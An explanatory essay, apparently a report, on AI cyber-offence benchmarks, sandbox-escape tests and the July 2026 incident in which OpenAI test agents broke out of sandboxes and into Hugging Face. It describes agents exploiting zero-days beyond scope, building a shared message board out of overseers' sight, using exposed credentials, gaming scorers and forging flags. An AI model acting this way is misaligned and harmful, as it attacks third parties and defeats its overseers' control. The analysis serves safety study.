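These figures were not all measured under the same conditions. OpenAI ran its own two models without the benchmark's six-hour limit, although it says this made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original paper but 25.95% in Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, which also reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Time limits probably explain part of the difference. In the paper, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview was still solving new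 ones well after two hours when the researchers let it continue.

*CyberGym* (2025) covers an earlier stage of exploitation, using 1,507 documented flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Agents in ExploitGym start with roughly that input, and many of ExploitGym's tasks come from CyberGym. In 2025 the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. Machine Heart reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Mythos 5 in 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that has compared published CyberGym scores, warns that the original paper tested only 300 tasks whereas Anthropic ran all 1,507, so the rise is real but hard to measure exactly.

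*CVE-Bench* (2025) is smaller, with 40 web-application flaws from the US government's vulnerability database, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Each flaw comes with containers, or isolated software environments, that host the vulnerable application, and a reference exploit to show that the attack works. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a new kind of agent, the tasks come with a "one-day" prompt that describes the flaw and a "zero-day" prompt that leaves the agent to work it out from the application's behaviour. The name "zero-day" is a little misleading, because the flaw already has a CVE number and is unknown only to the agent.

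The first CVE-Bench results, in March 2025, ranged from 7% to 12.5%. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. That score comes from version 1.0 of the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* uses a later version because an audit found problems with the original scoring.

A model that scores high on old flaws may have read about them in training. ExploitBench contains 41 documented flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark scores models on a ladder from reaching the vulnerable code to gaining full control. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the benchmark supplies the patches and debugging tools, and that the score combines five attempts at each flaw. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and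 recalled a different known one.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that dated from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memory can't explain the whole drop from 100%, because the new version measures only how often the agent achieves full code execution, and OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may not allow that.

### When the unknown weakness is the assignment

In all these benchmarks, the designers know about a flaw before the agent starts. In other tests, the agent has to find one. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the CyberGym approach to the full sequence of discovering a flaw, producing an input that triggers it and writing a patch. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects. These flaws are also on record, so a tester can mark the answers.

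AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by AISI. Its design had been through a security review and had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so the models had to find a way in that its builders had not put there. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

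Nobody had planned any route that Astra took on its own through Zero Energy, but finding such a route was the assignment. AlphaGo's Move 37 is similar in this respect, as are zero-days that a model finds when asked to look for them. Expert assessors working with OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run code in browsers with strong defences. Work on CyberGym had already uncovered 34 zero-days in 2025.

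An agent can also find a zero-day while working on a different task. Astra was supposed to exploit 20 recent, documented Chrome flaws that OpenAI specified, but it discovered and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. OpenAI is disclosing both to the software's maintainers. Finding them took the same kind of skill as finding zero-days on request.

Finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Such a model would do relatively well on a discovery task and relatively badly on ExploitGym. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, made a set of 226 challenges on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

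### A benchmark for leaving the sandbox

AISI has also tested whether agents can exploit documented flaws in sandboxes themselves. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built 18 tasks in which an agent starts inside a container of the kind developers often use to isolate agents, and the flag lies outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that forms a second sandbox, so an agent that escapes the container still cannot reach real systems.

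The prompt gives the agent the objective of escaping but does not identify the weakness the designers included. Every task in the benchmark uses a documented type of weakness, and the designers wrote a reference solution for each task to confirm that the weakness can be exploited. The weaknesses range from configuration mistakes that an expert could exploit in minutes to flaws that require a long series of steps. Agents still found four solutions that the designers had not planned, which the designers then blocked.

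To separate discovery from exploitation, Marchand and colleagues repeated the tasks with a hint that named the weakness. With a small budget of text, both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with the hint, which suggests that difficulty finding the weakness held them back early on. With a larger budget, the hint roughly doubled Opus's success on hard tasks but helped GPT-5 little.

In the first round of testing, which AISI summarizes in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty, and no model solved a task at the top two levels. Within about two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 40 times as much text per attempt, and Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the agent had caused the sandbox to crash.

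### What a score licenses

Success on one of these benchmarks is good evidence that a specific model, with a given scaffold and budget, can exploit a specific flaw under test conditions, which are often easier than real ones. Wang and colleagues tested models through programmes that lift the usual filters for approved security research. When they restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools.

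Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks, and Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging that a flaw was unusable. Those two models may sometimes have been right, because the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task and some flaws may not be exploitable. A score of 42% therefore doesn't mean that the agent can't exploit the other 58% of flaws, and a perfect score may be impossible.

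A high score also does not show that an agent will attack anything unasked, since every agent in these tests was instructed to attack. Capability can even rise while propensity falls. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its November 2026 model better at discovering vulnerabilities and less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

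### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times in a sandbox and it never escapes. If each run independently has the same probability *p* of an escape, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% for *p* = 1%. A higher *p* would make this result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below about 1%.

The same reasoning works for any number of runs *n*. The upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

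Even with a limit of 1%, an agent could escape almost 100 times in 10,000 runs. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. The approximation breaks down with very few runs, but the exact formula still works. Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on each task, and five failures on one task are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt.

The calculation also covers only runs like the ones in the sample. Suppose the 300 runs were spread over 18 documented weaknesses, and the agent failed to exploit any of them. The testers would learn a fair amount about those 18. To draw a conclusion about other weaknesses, they would have to treat the 18 as a random sample, and the sample size would then be 18, not 300. Even if the agent could never exploit any of the 18, it might still be able to exploit up to 15% of the larger set of weaknesses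 they came from. The 18 would also not be a random sample, because designers choose weaknesses that are already documented and that they can reproduce. More runs on the same 18 tasks would not correct for that.

A new model or a larger budget also changes the sample, as AISI's hardest tasks showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution, added a few days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

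### What a list of weaknesses is good for

When a flaw is documented, defenders can look up which versions of the software have it, find the machines that run them and install the patch. If they have a reference exploit, they can also confirm that it no longer works. Marchand and colleagues recommend careful configuration against the simpler weaknesses in their benchmark and prompt patching against the others. Patches can be incomplete, and work on CyberGym uncovered 18 past patches that were, but the flaws they were meant to fix had already been located.

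An unanticipated route offers no such starting point, because nobody has listed it. Testers can often close the route and add it to their list after an agent has used it, but any harm from that use has already happened. Some routes also contain no fault that a patch could repair. The boat in the lagoon scored its points in the ordinary way, and an agent that uses a permitted connection for an unexpected purpose may not exploit any software flaw.

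Security engineers can reply that they have never relied on lists of known vulnerabilities alone, because some measures work against a route whether or not anyone has thought of it. An agent without access to a password, for example, can't misuse it in a way nobody foresaw. The defences in ExploitGym similarly make whole classes of attack harder instead of repairing one flaw. With the defences on, agents repeated only 69 of their 369 successes, and the two strongest models accounted for 66 of those. Some of the other 300 might have failed on a second attempt anyway, but the protection was clearly substantial.

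A second barrier can help when the first one fails. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends putting a container inside a virtual machine rather than relying on the container alone. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each of two barriers, and the two fail independently, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both. If the same stolen password opens both, the chance is still 1 in 100. OpenAI lists independence between security controls among the lessons of its July 2026 incident.

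General measures still leave open whatever the task requires, such as the connection an agent uses to install software, and an unforeseen route may run through that connection.

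## How the two differ: known, asked for, permitted

People often contrast an agent that exploits a known vulnerability with one that finds its own way out of a sandbox. That contrast combines three separate questions. Who knew about the weakness before the agent used it? Did anyone ask or train the agent to look for weaknesses of that kind? And did the agent have permission to use this one? An agent can leave a sandbox through a flaw that has been public for years, and it can discover a new flaw because somebody told it to look. (A weakness here is any opening that an agent uses, including a gap in how a test is scored.)

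### Cases for each combination

Often some people know about a weakness and others don't. A flaw with a CVE number is on public record, but the owner of a particular server may not know that the server has it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, using weak passwords and other weaknesses that took only basic techniques to exploit. Attackers routinely try these techniques, but the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

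The people who plant a flaw can also overlook an easier way in. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, reports that most of its models' solutions to hacking-competition challenges were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough.

In the table below, a weakness counts as known if it was already public or is so common that attackers routinely check for it. The two examples from training come from OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident.

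| What the agent did | Known? | Asked to find or use flaws? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the documented flaw that ExploitGym assigned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entered real companies' systems through weak passwords during an Anthropic test | Yes, as a common mistake | Yes | No |
| Solved a competition challenge by a shortcut its authors had missed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Used a zero-day to get out of OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 | No | Yes | No |
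| Tried a stranger's access token, already exposed online, while looking for a missing data file in training | Yes | No | No |
| Used a flaw in the test setup to copy a hidden program that it had to recreate in training | No | No | No |
| Downloaded a newer version of the code it had to repair, which contained the repair | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Ran up a huge score through an unknown bug in Q\*bert | No | No | Unclear |

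Agents asked to attack something have exploited both known and previously unknown weaknesses, with and without permission. Agents given ordinary tasks have also exploited both kinds without permission.

Clear cases where an agent had permission but no request are harder to find, because permission to use a flaw usually comes with a request to look for one. In two coding tasks, OpenAI's o3 read a later version of the code over the internet connection that CAISI had opened for installing packages. CAISI counts this as cheating, although the connection was allowed. In Q\*bert, the agent only pressed the game's ordinary controls, and nobody had made a rule against the result. The combination is still possible, because many companies publicly invite outsiders to test their systems and report flaws, and an agent could come across a flaw in one of those systems while doing something else.

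### A server that crashed the wrong way

An agent can attack the assigned machine, as requested, through a well-known weakness and still take an unintended route. In one task from CAISI's runs of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a documented flaw by sending a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an infinite loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring system recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had become unresponsive.

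CAISI examined 15 tasks from its internal version of the benchmark and found that OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, like GPT-4o, had caused the required effect without using the assigned flaw. Several models often found the same loophole in the same task, which suggests that the design of those tasks mattered more than the tendencies of any one model. Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs contain a success of this kind. The corresponding figure for Cybench, a set of competition challenges, is 0.3%, counting cases where agents found flags and solutions online.

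GPT-4o relied on two weaknesses. Security engineers have known for decades that a flood of data can crash a server, but the testers apparently had not realised that their scoring system would accept such a crash. The agent was told to make this server fail, and the server was in scope. Only the method was unintended, because the test was meant to measure skill with the documented flaw. Either method would have worked for an attacker who just wanted the server offline.

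CVE-Bench's developers found similar shortcuts in the benchmark's public version. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a task in which the agent has to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at this fairly complex task. The agent was contacting the server itself instead of attacking the application, and it passed because the scoring system checked only whether anything had reached the server.

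After the developers made the server accept traffic only from the application, success rates fell by up to 10%. In nine other tasks, agents could pass by sending the database a command containing a telltale instruction, even if that instruction never ran. The developers now require the agent to extract specific data, and success rates have fallen by up to 32.5%. Some of that fall may be unrelated to shortcuts, because extracting data is also harder than what the old check required.

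### A broken challenge in 2024

The *o1 system card* describes an incident in OpenAI's tests of o1-preview in which it is less clear whether the agent had permission. The tested version lacked the additional safety training given to the released model. The model's task was to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a container it could reach over a network, but a bug prevented the container from starting.

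When the model couldn't connect, it scanned the network for the container. It came across a management interface on the host, the machine that runs the containers. A misconfiguration had left this interface within reach. The model used it to locate the broken container and briefly tried to find out why it would not start. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container with an instruction to print the flag, and read the flag in the output.

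OpenAI had exposed the interface by mistake, but the interface itself had no flaw and worked as it would for any administrator. The model's task was to exploit the software in the container, and using the host was not part of that task. OpenAI calls the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. But it also sees elements of power-seeking, because the model found its goal impossible, gained access to more resources, and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. AI safety researchers have long worried about this pattern, since extra resources are useful for almost any goal.

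These judgements apply to different steps. A technician would also look for a missing container and try to find out why it wouldn't start. If the model had repaired the container and then attacked the software, the test would have measured what OpenAI wanted. Instead, the model printed the flag from a new copy of the container, skipping the exploit that the challenge was meant to test.

OpenAI could also be relaxed because its infrastructure did not depend on that barrier for security. That limited the harm the route could do, but it doesn't show whether the model had permission to take it. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not observed the same reward hacking in the full version of o1. The model may really have changed, or it may never have had the same opportunity, since the route had needed both a broken challenge and an exposed interface.

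### Who can give permission

A tester who allows something in general may not have thought about what an agent could do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access by design, so none had to escape a sandbox to get online. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

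AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people or to avoid deceiving anyone. It was not clear beforehand that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise seem impossible to complete within its intended scope, but some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

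In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He compares them to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

Schneier may well be right about the rules AISI wrote, but AISI could give permission only for its own systems. The maintainer had not agreed to be part of a test, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. An agent that attacks a system needs permission from the system's owner as well as from whoever set the task. If the prompt doesn't mention a target, the tester's wishes may be unclear, but the owner still hasn't consented.

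The same reasoning applies to the companies that Claude models attacked. In a longer assessment from September 2026, Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. The attacks were still unauthorised because the companies had not agreed to them.

### Two senses of "trained to search"

People who say an agent was trained to search for flaws may mean that its prompt instructs it to, as in a capture-the-flag task. They may also mean that its training reinforced searching, which can happen without anyone intending it.

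OpenAI found cases of unintended reinforcement when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July 2026 incident. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time. The interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full administrative rights, and used them to change the time. The task had nothing to do with security, but the agent received a positive reward, as did the agent that copied the hidden program.

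OpenAI reports that agents probed their environment most often when a tool or connection they expected was missing or faulty. The company tries to repair tasks with these faults but finds it difficult to catch them all in very large training runs. It also found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. We would expect this increase if the rewards were strengthening the habit, but we can't tell from a single run how much of it they caused.

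An instruction applies to one task and usually comes with a target. A reinforced habit has no particular target, so it may appear in work unrelated to security. Anyone with the prompt can read the instruction, but OpenAI had to review the models' reasoning and actions in past training runs to find the habit. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it never asked for a search, even though its own training encouraged one.

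Developers can't simply penalise every surprising route in training, because some are welcome, and OpenAI finds it hard to separate those from the unwelcome ones. Learning to look beyond the obvious method may lead one agent to find a quicker way to run a permitted calculation and another to take over a neighbouring machine.

### Is an escape just the same skill?

Some commentators think there is no real difference between exploiting an assigned flaw and escaping from a sandbox. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

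1. Finding and exploiting flaws is one general skill, which developers train and test.
2. The skill needed to break into a system is the same whether or not the system is in scope.
3. An agent that escapes in order to reach its goal is using this skill for the purpose it learned in training.
4. Therefore, an escape is the skill working as trained.

TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* says that models escape from test environments mainly because "they are designed to do exactly that". The essay *stable systems have stable outputs* argues that AI systems do as they are trained, and that the tester's intentions "do not enter the equation" because nobody tells the AI what they are.

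The claim that finding and exploiting flaws is a general skill is mostly right, because the ability carries over from permitted targets to forbidden ones. The agents of July 2026 attacked the environment around the test with the abilities that ExploitGym measures.

Scope does not change how difficult a break-in is. But an agent has to choose a target before it can attack one, and the argument wrongly assumes that this choice follows from the agent's skill at breaking in.

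Anthropic's September assessment comes close to testing this directly. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into the chat application of a fictional company, failed to find the flag, and attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. Researchers later edited the record of the run at certain points and had the model continue from there many times.

| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company's system |
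|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| Added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| Added a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| Added an operator's note stating that access was prohibited | 0% |

The model's skill was the same in all four conditions. More evidence that the company was real hardly affected the model's behaviour, but evidence that the model lacked authorisation made a large difference. With the banner in place, almost all of its remaining actions were read-only and involved no attempt to get past a login.

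This was one model in one incident, and a reply based on it would be weak if more skilled models always crossed more limits. But AISI found no clear trend in either direction in how often different models tried to cheat on its security tasks. It concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect. Results from Anthropic's newer models also support the distinction. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, but in a simulated version of an incident it took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

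The software and instructions around a model can also affect how often it goes out of bounds. OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the scaffold and standing instructions from its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. The evidence would be stronger with figures for how many assigned flaws the agents could still exploit under those conditions, because an agent that accomplishes less overall will also escape less often.

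A defender of the argument can reply that models also learn respect for scope through training. NYU's *What Went Wrong* reports NYU professor Justin Cappos's view that models pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless developers explicitly train them otherwise. On this view, a model that has learned to reach goals but not to observe limits should be expected to escape.

That may explain many escapes, and OpenAI's records suggest that some training actively rewarded crossing limits. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that there is no difference. If developers have to train respect for scope separately, it is distinct from skill at finding flaws, and a model can have much of one and little of the other. The third step of the argument also assumes that developers want the goal reached by any method, but in ExploitGym they don't, since a flag obtained through another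 flaw doesn't count.

The argument is more persuasive as a warning. Developers would struggle to remove a model's ability to escape while keeping its ability to do authorised security work. They therefore have to influence which targets it chooses and build barriers for when it chooses badly. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace, one of the experts TechRadar consulted, likewise argues that developers need to define which methods are unacceptable, and that the infrastructure should enforce those limits so that nobody has to rely on the model to follow them.

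### Was it "rogue"?

Many headlines about the July 2026 incident said OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, two experts disagree about whether the word fits. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects it because "It was asked to do something, and it did it", though he adds that it basically cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He says an instruction to solve a task turned into something clearly unintended, and that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve it.

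Woodward addresses whether anyone had asked the agent to act, and Hobbhahn addresses whether it had permission to do what it did. Neither suggests that the agent had developed malicious goals of its own. On what was already known, Woodward also observes that the agent did not invent a wholly new method of hacking. This is compatible with its use of a zero-day, because a familiar method can uncover a flaw that nobody has found before.

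They disagree about how much the request covered. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit assigned flaws, and copying the answers would not have met that request even if the answers had been on OpenAI's own machines. So "it did it" is too generous, as Woodward himself implies by calling the behaviour cheating. He has a better case about motive, because the agents were still trying to get credit for the task they had been given, and the word "rogue" may make people imagine a rebellion.

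### Blaming the sandbox

Other experts put the fault mainly on the people who built and ran the test environment. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI probably should have cut the environment off from the rest of the world, though he said he did not know the details of the setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calls the incident a major security failure.

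These critics are addressing who should have prevented the harm, and they can be right about that whatever one thinks of the agent's conduct. Owners who forget to lock their study are careless, but a house-sitter who goes in and reads their private papers has still done something wrong. Hobbhahn calls the agent's behaviour rogue and also insists that a company building such systems must be able to contain them.

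In July 2026, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because the prompts had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. By September, after studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also holds that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

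## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass the test.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI gave its account in a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

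Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at tasks and to work with other agents. A smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced.

### Notes in a package service

OpenAI's sandboxes got software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally, rather than directly from the internet. Artifactory itself could reach the internet. Many sandboxes shared it and used the same login.

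On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. After working on the task for a long time, the agent tried to get the package service to contact outside systems for it. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file in the service.

On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the package service asking for it, although it doubted this would work. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and started adding their own. Over time the notes became a message board. The agents wrote the notes using the login OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting a vulnerability.

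OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone and had put them in separate sandboxes. But agents in all the sandboxes had access to one place where they could leave text, so they weren't fully isolated from each other. To isolate them, OpenAI would have had to change what agents could write there or which agents could read it.

By May 26, agents had also reached the internet through the package service, this time by exploiting a vulnerability, partly using information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which had a controlled connection to the web, found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

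An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May.

### The outage and the rebuild

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and gave themselves administrator rights, and they could soon run their own commands on the service. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

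The agents' heavy traffic brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI investigated and found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. It also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory.

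The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Some of their colleagues, however, had seen it in May and June. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

The repairs blocked the old route. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent used it to open a public web page. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

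### Into Hugging Face

Agents also found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service, again without exploiting a flaw. METR traces the main message board to an agent that had decided its ExploitGym task was impossible. The agent had discovered that it could create entries in the service, and about seven hours later it used one to ask for help. OpenAI dates the start of the board to about 4 p.m. UTC on July 8, and METR dates it to about 11 p.m. OpenAI's time probably marks a test entry, and METR's the first real message. Within three hours of that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

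On July 9, two agents independently gained full control inside the virtual machine that surrounded their sandbox. One of them tried and failed to reach the internet directly, then got out by exploiting the package service. Agents also broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run CyberGym. They found no solutions there, but the application gave them a convenient base for later attacks.

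On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private files, including credentials for the company's own systems. Hundreds of agents joined in. That afternoon, one of them found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI describes the flaws that allowed the file disclosure and the command execution as zero-days.

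In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, obtained a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 13, they also tried to change Hugging Face's own code, but the change never reached its live systems.

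By then, activity had fallen sharply. Many agents had stopped at the same moment around 1:30 a.m. on July 12, including all those METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. One of them thought the errors it was getting might be due to maintenance and decided to wait until the service recovered.

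### Detection

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not identify the model. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

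Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, some of them noticed that their machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw. They downloaded an exploit for it, adapted it and used it to escape a container. Agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

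A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials at 12:03 UTC that day. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent solved its challenge in the intended way at 5:34 p.m. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs three minutes later.

OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on July 20, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

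OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company has used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so it is harder to judge how well the system would detect a route that nobody has seen before.

### What was known, asked for and permitted

The table applies the three questions to the main steps. From June 26 onward, the agents in it were working on security evaluations, so they had been told to exploit flaws, but only in their assigned targets.

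| Date | What agents did | Was the weakness known? | Asked to exploit flaws? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another in the package service | No flaw needed | No | Not intended, but OpenAI describes no rule against it |
| By May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | OpenAI's report doesn't specify | Unclear | No |
| June 26 | Became administrators of the package service | No | Yes, in other software | No |
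| July 8 | Started a new message board | No flaw needed | Yes, in other software | No |
| July 8–9 | Regained internet access | No | Yes, in other software | No |
| July 10–11 | Used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed | Yes, the credentials were public | Yes, in other software | No |
| July 11 | Read private files and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | No | Yes, in other software | No |
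| July 19 | Escaped a container through a published Linux flaw | Yes | Yes, in other software | No |

The agents used any route that worked. Some routes relied on zero-days, one on a publicly known flaw, and others on no software flaw at all. Calling the incident a zero-day attack therefore leaves out the message board, which let agents share discoveries and continue one another's work.

On July 9, agents began using another zero-day in the package service to try to run their own software on an assigned target. That flaw now has a CVE number, so an agent using it today would be exploiting a known vulnerability, though still without permission.

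The hacking task was to exploit flaws, but the package service, the application on Modal and Hugging Face's servers were not assigned targets. According to METR, the instructions also made clear that an agent should use only the assigned vulnerability and that it would fail if it used another approach. The instructions to hack don't explain everything, because the first notes came from an agent that needed a protein file, and the first recorded attempt to get online through the package service came from one filling in a spreadsheet.

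### Why agents with a flag kept going

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested how the benchmark probably generated its flags. Another agent later confirmed the method against a real flag. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had a universal cheat within four hours. This cheat let them produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything.

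The agents thought this would not be enough. Once online, some of them had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which describe the benchmark's AI judge. They expected this judge to reject a flag that they had worked out instead of capturing, and the instructions also suggested that it would. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned" because they thought the judge would notice.

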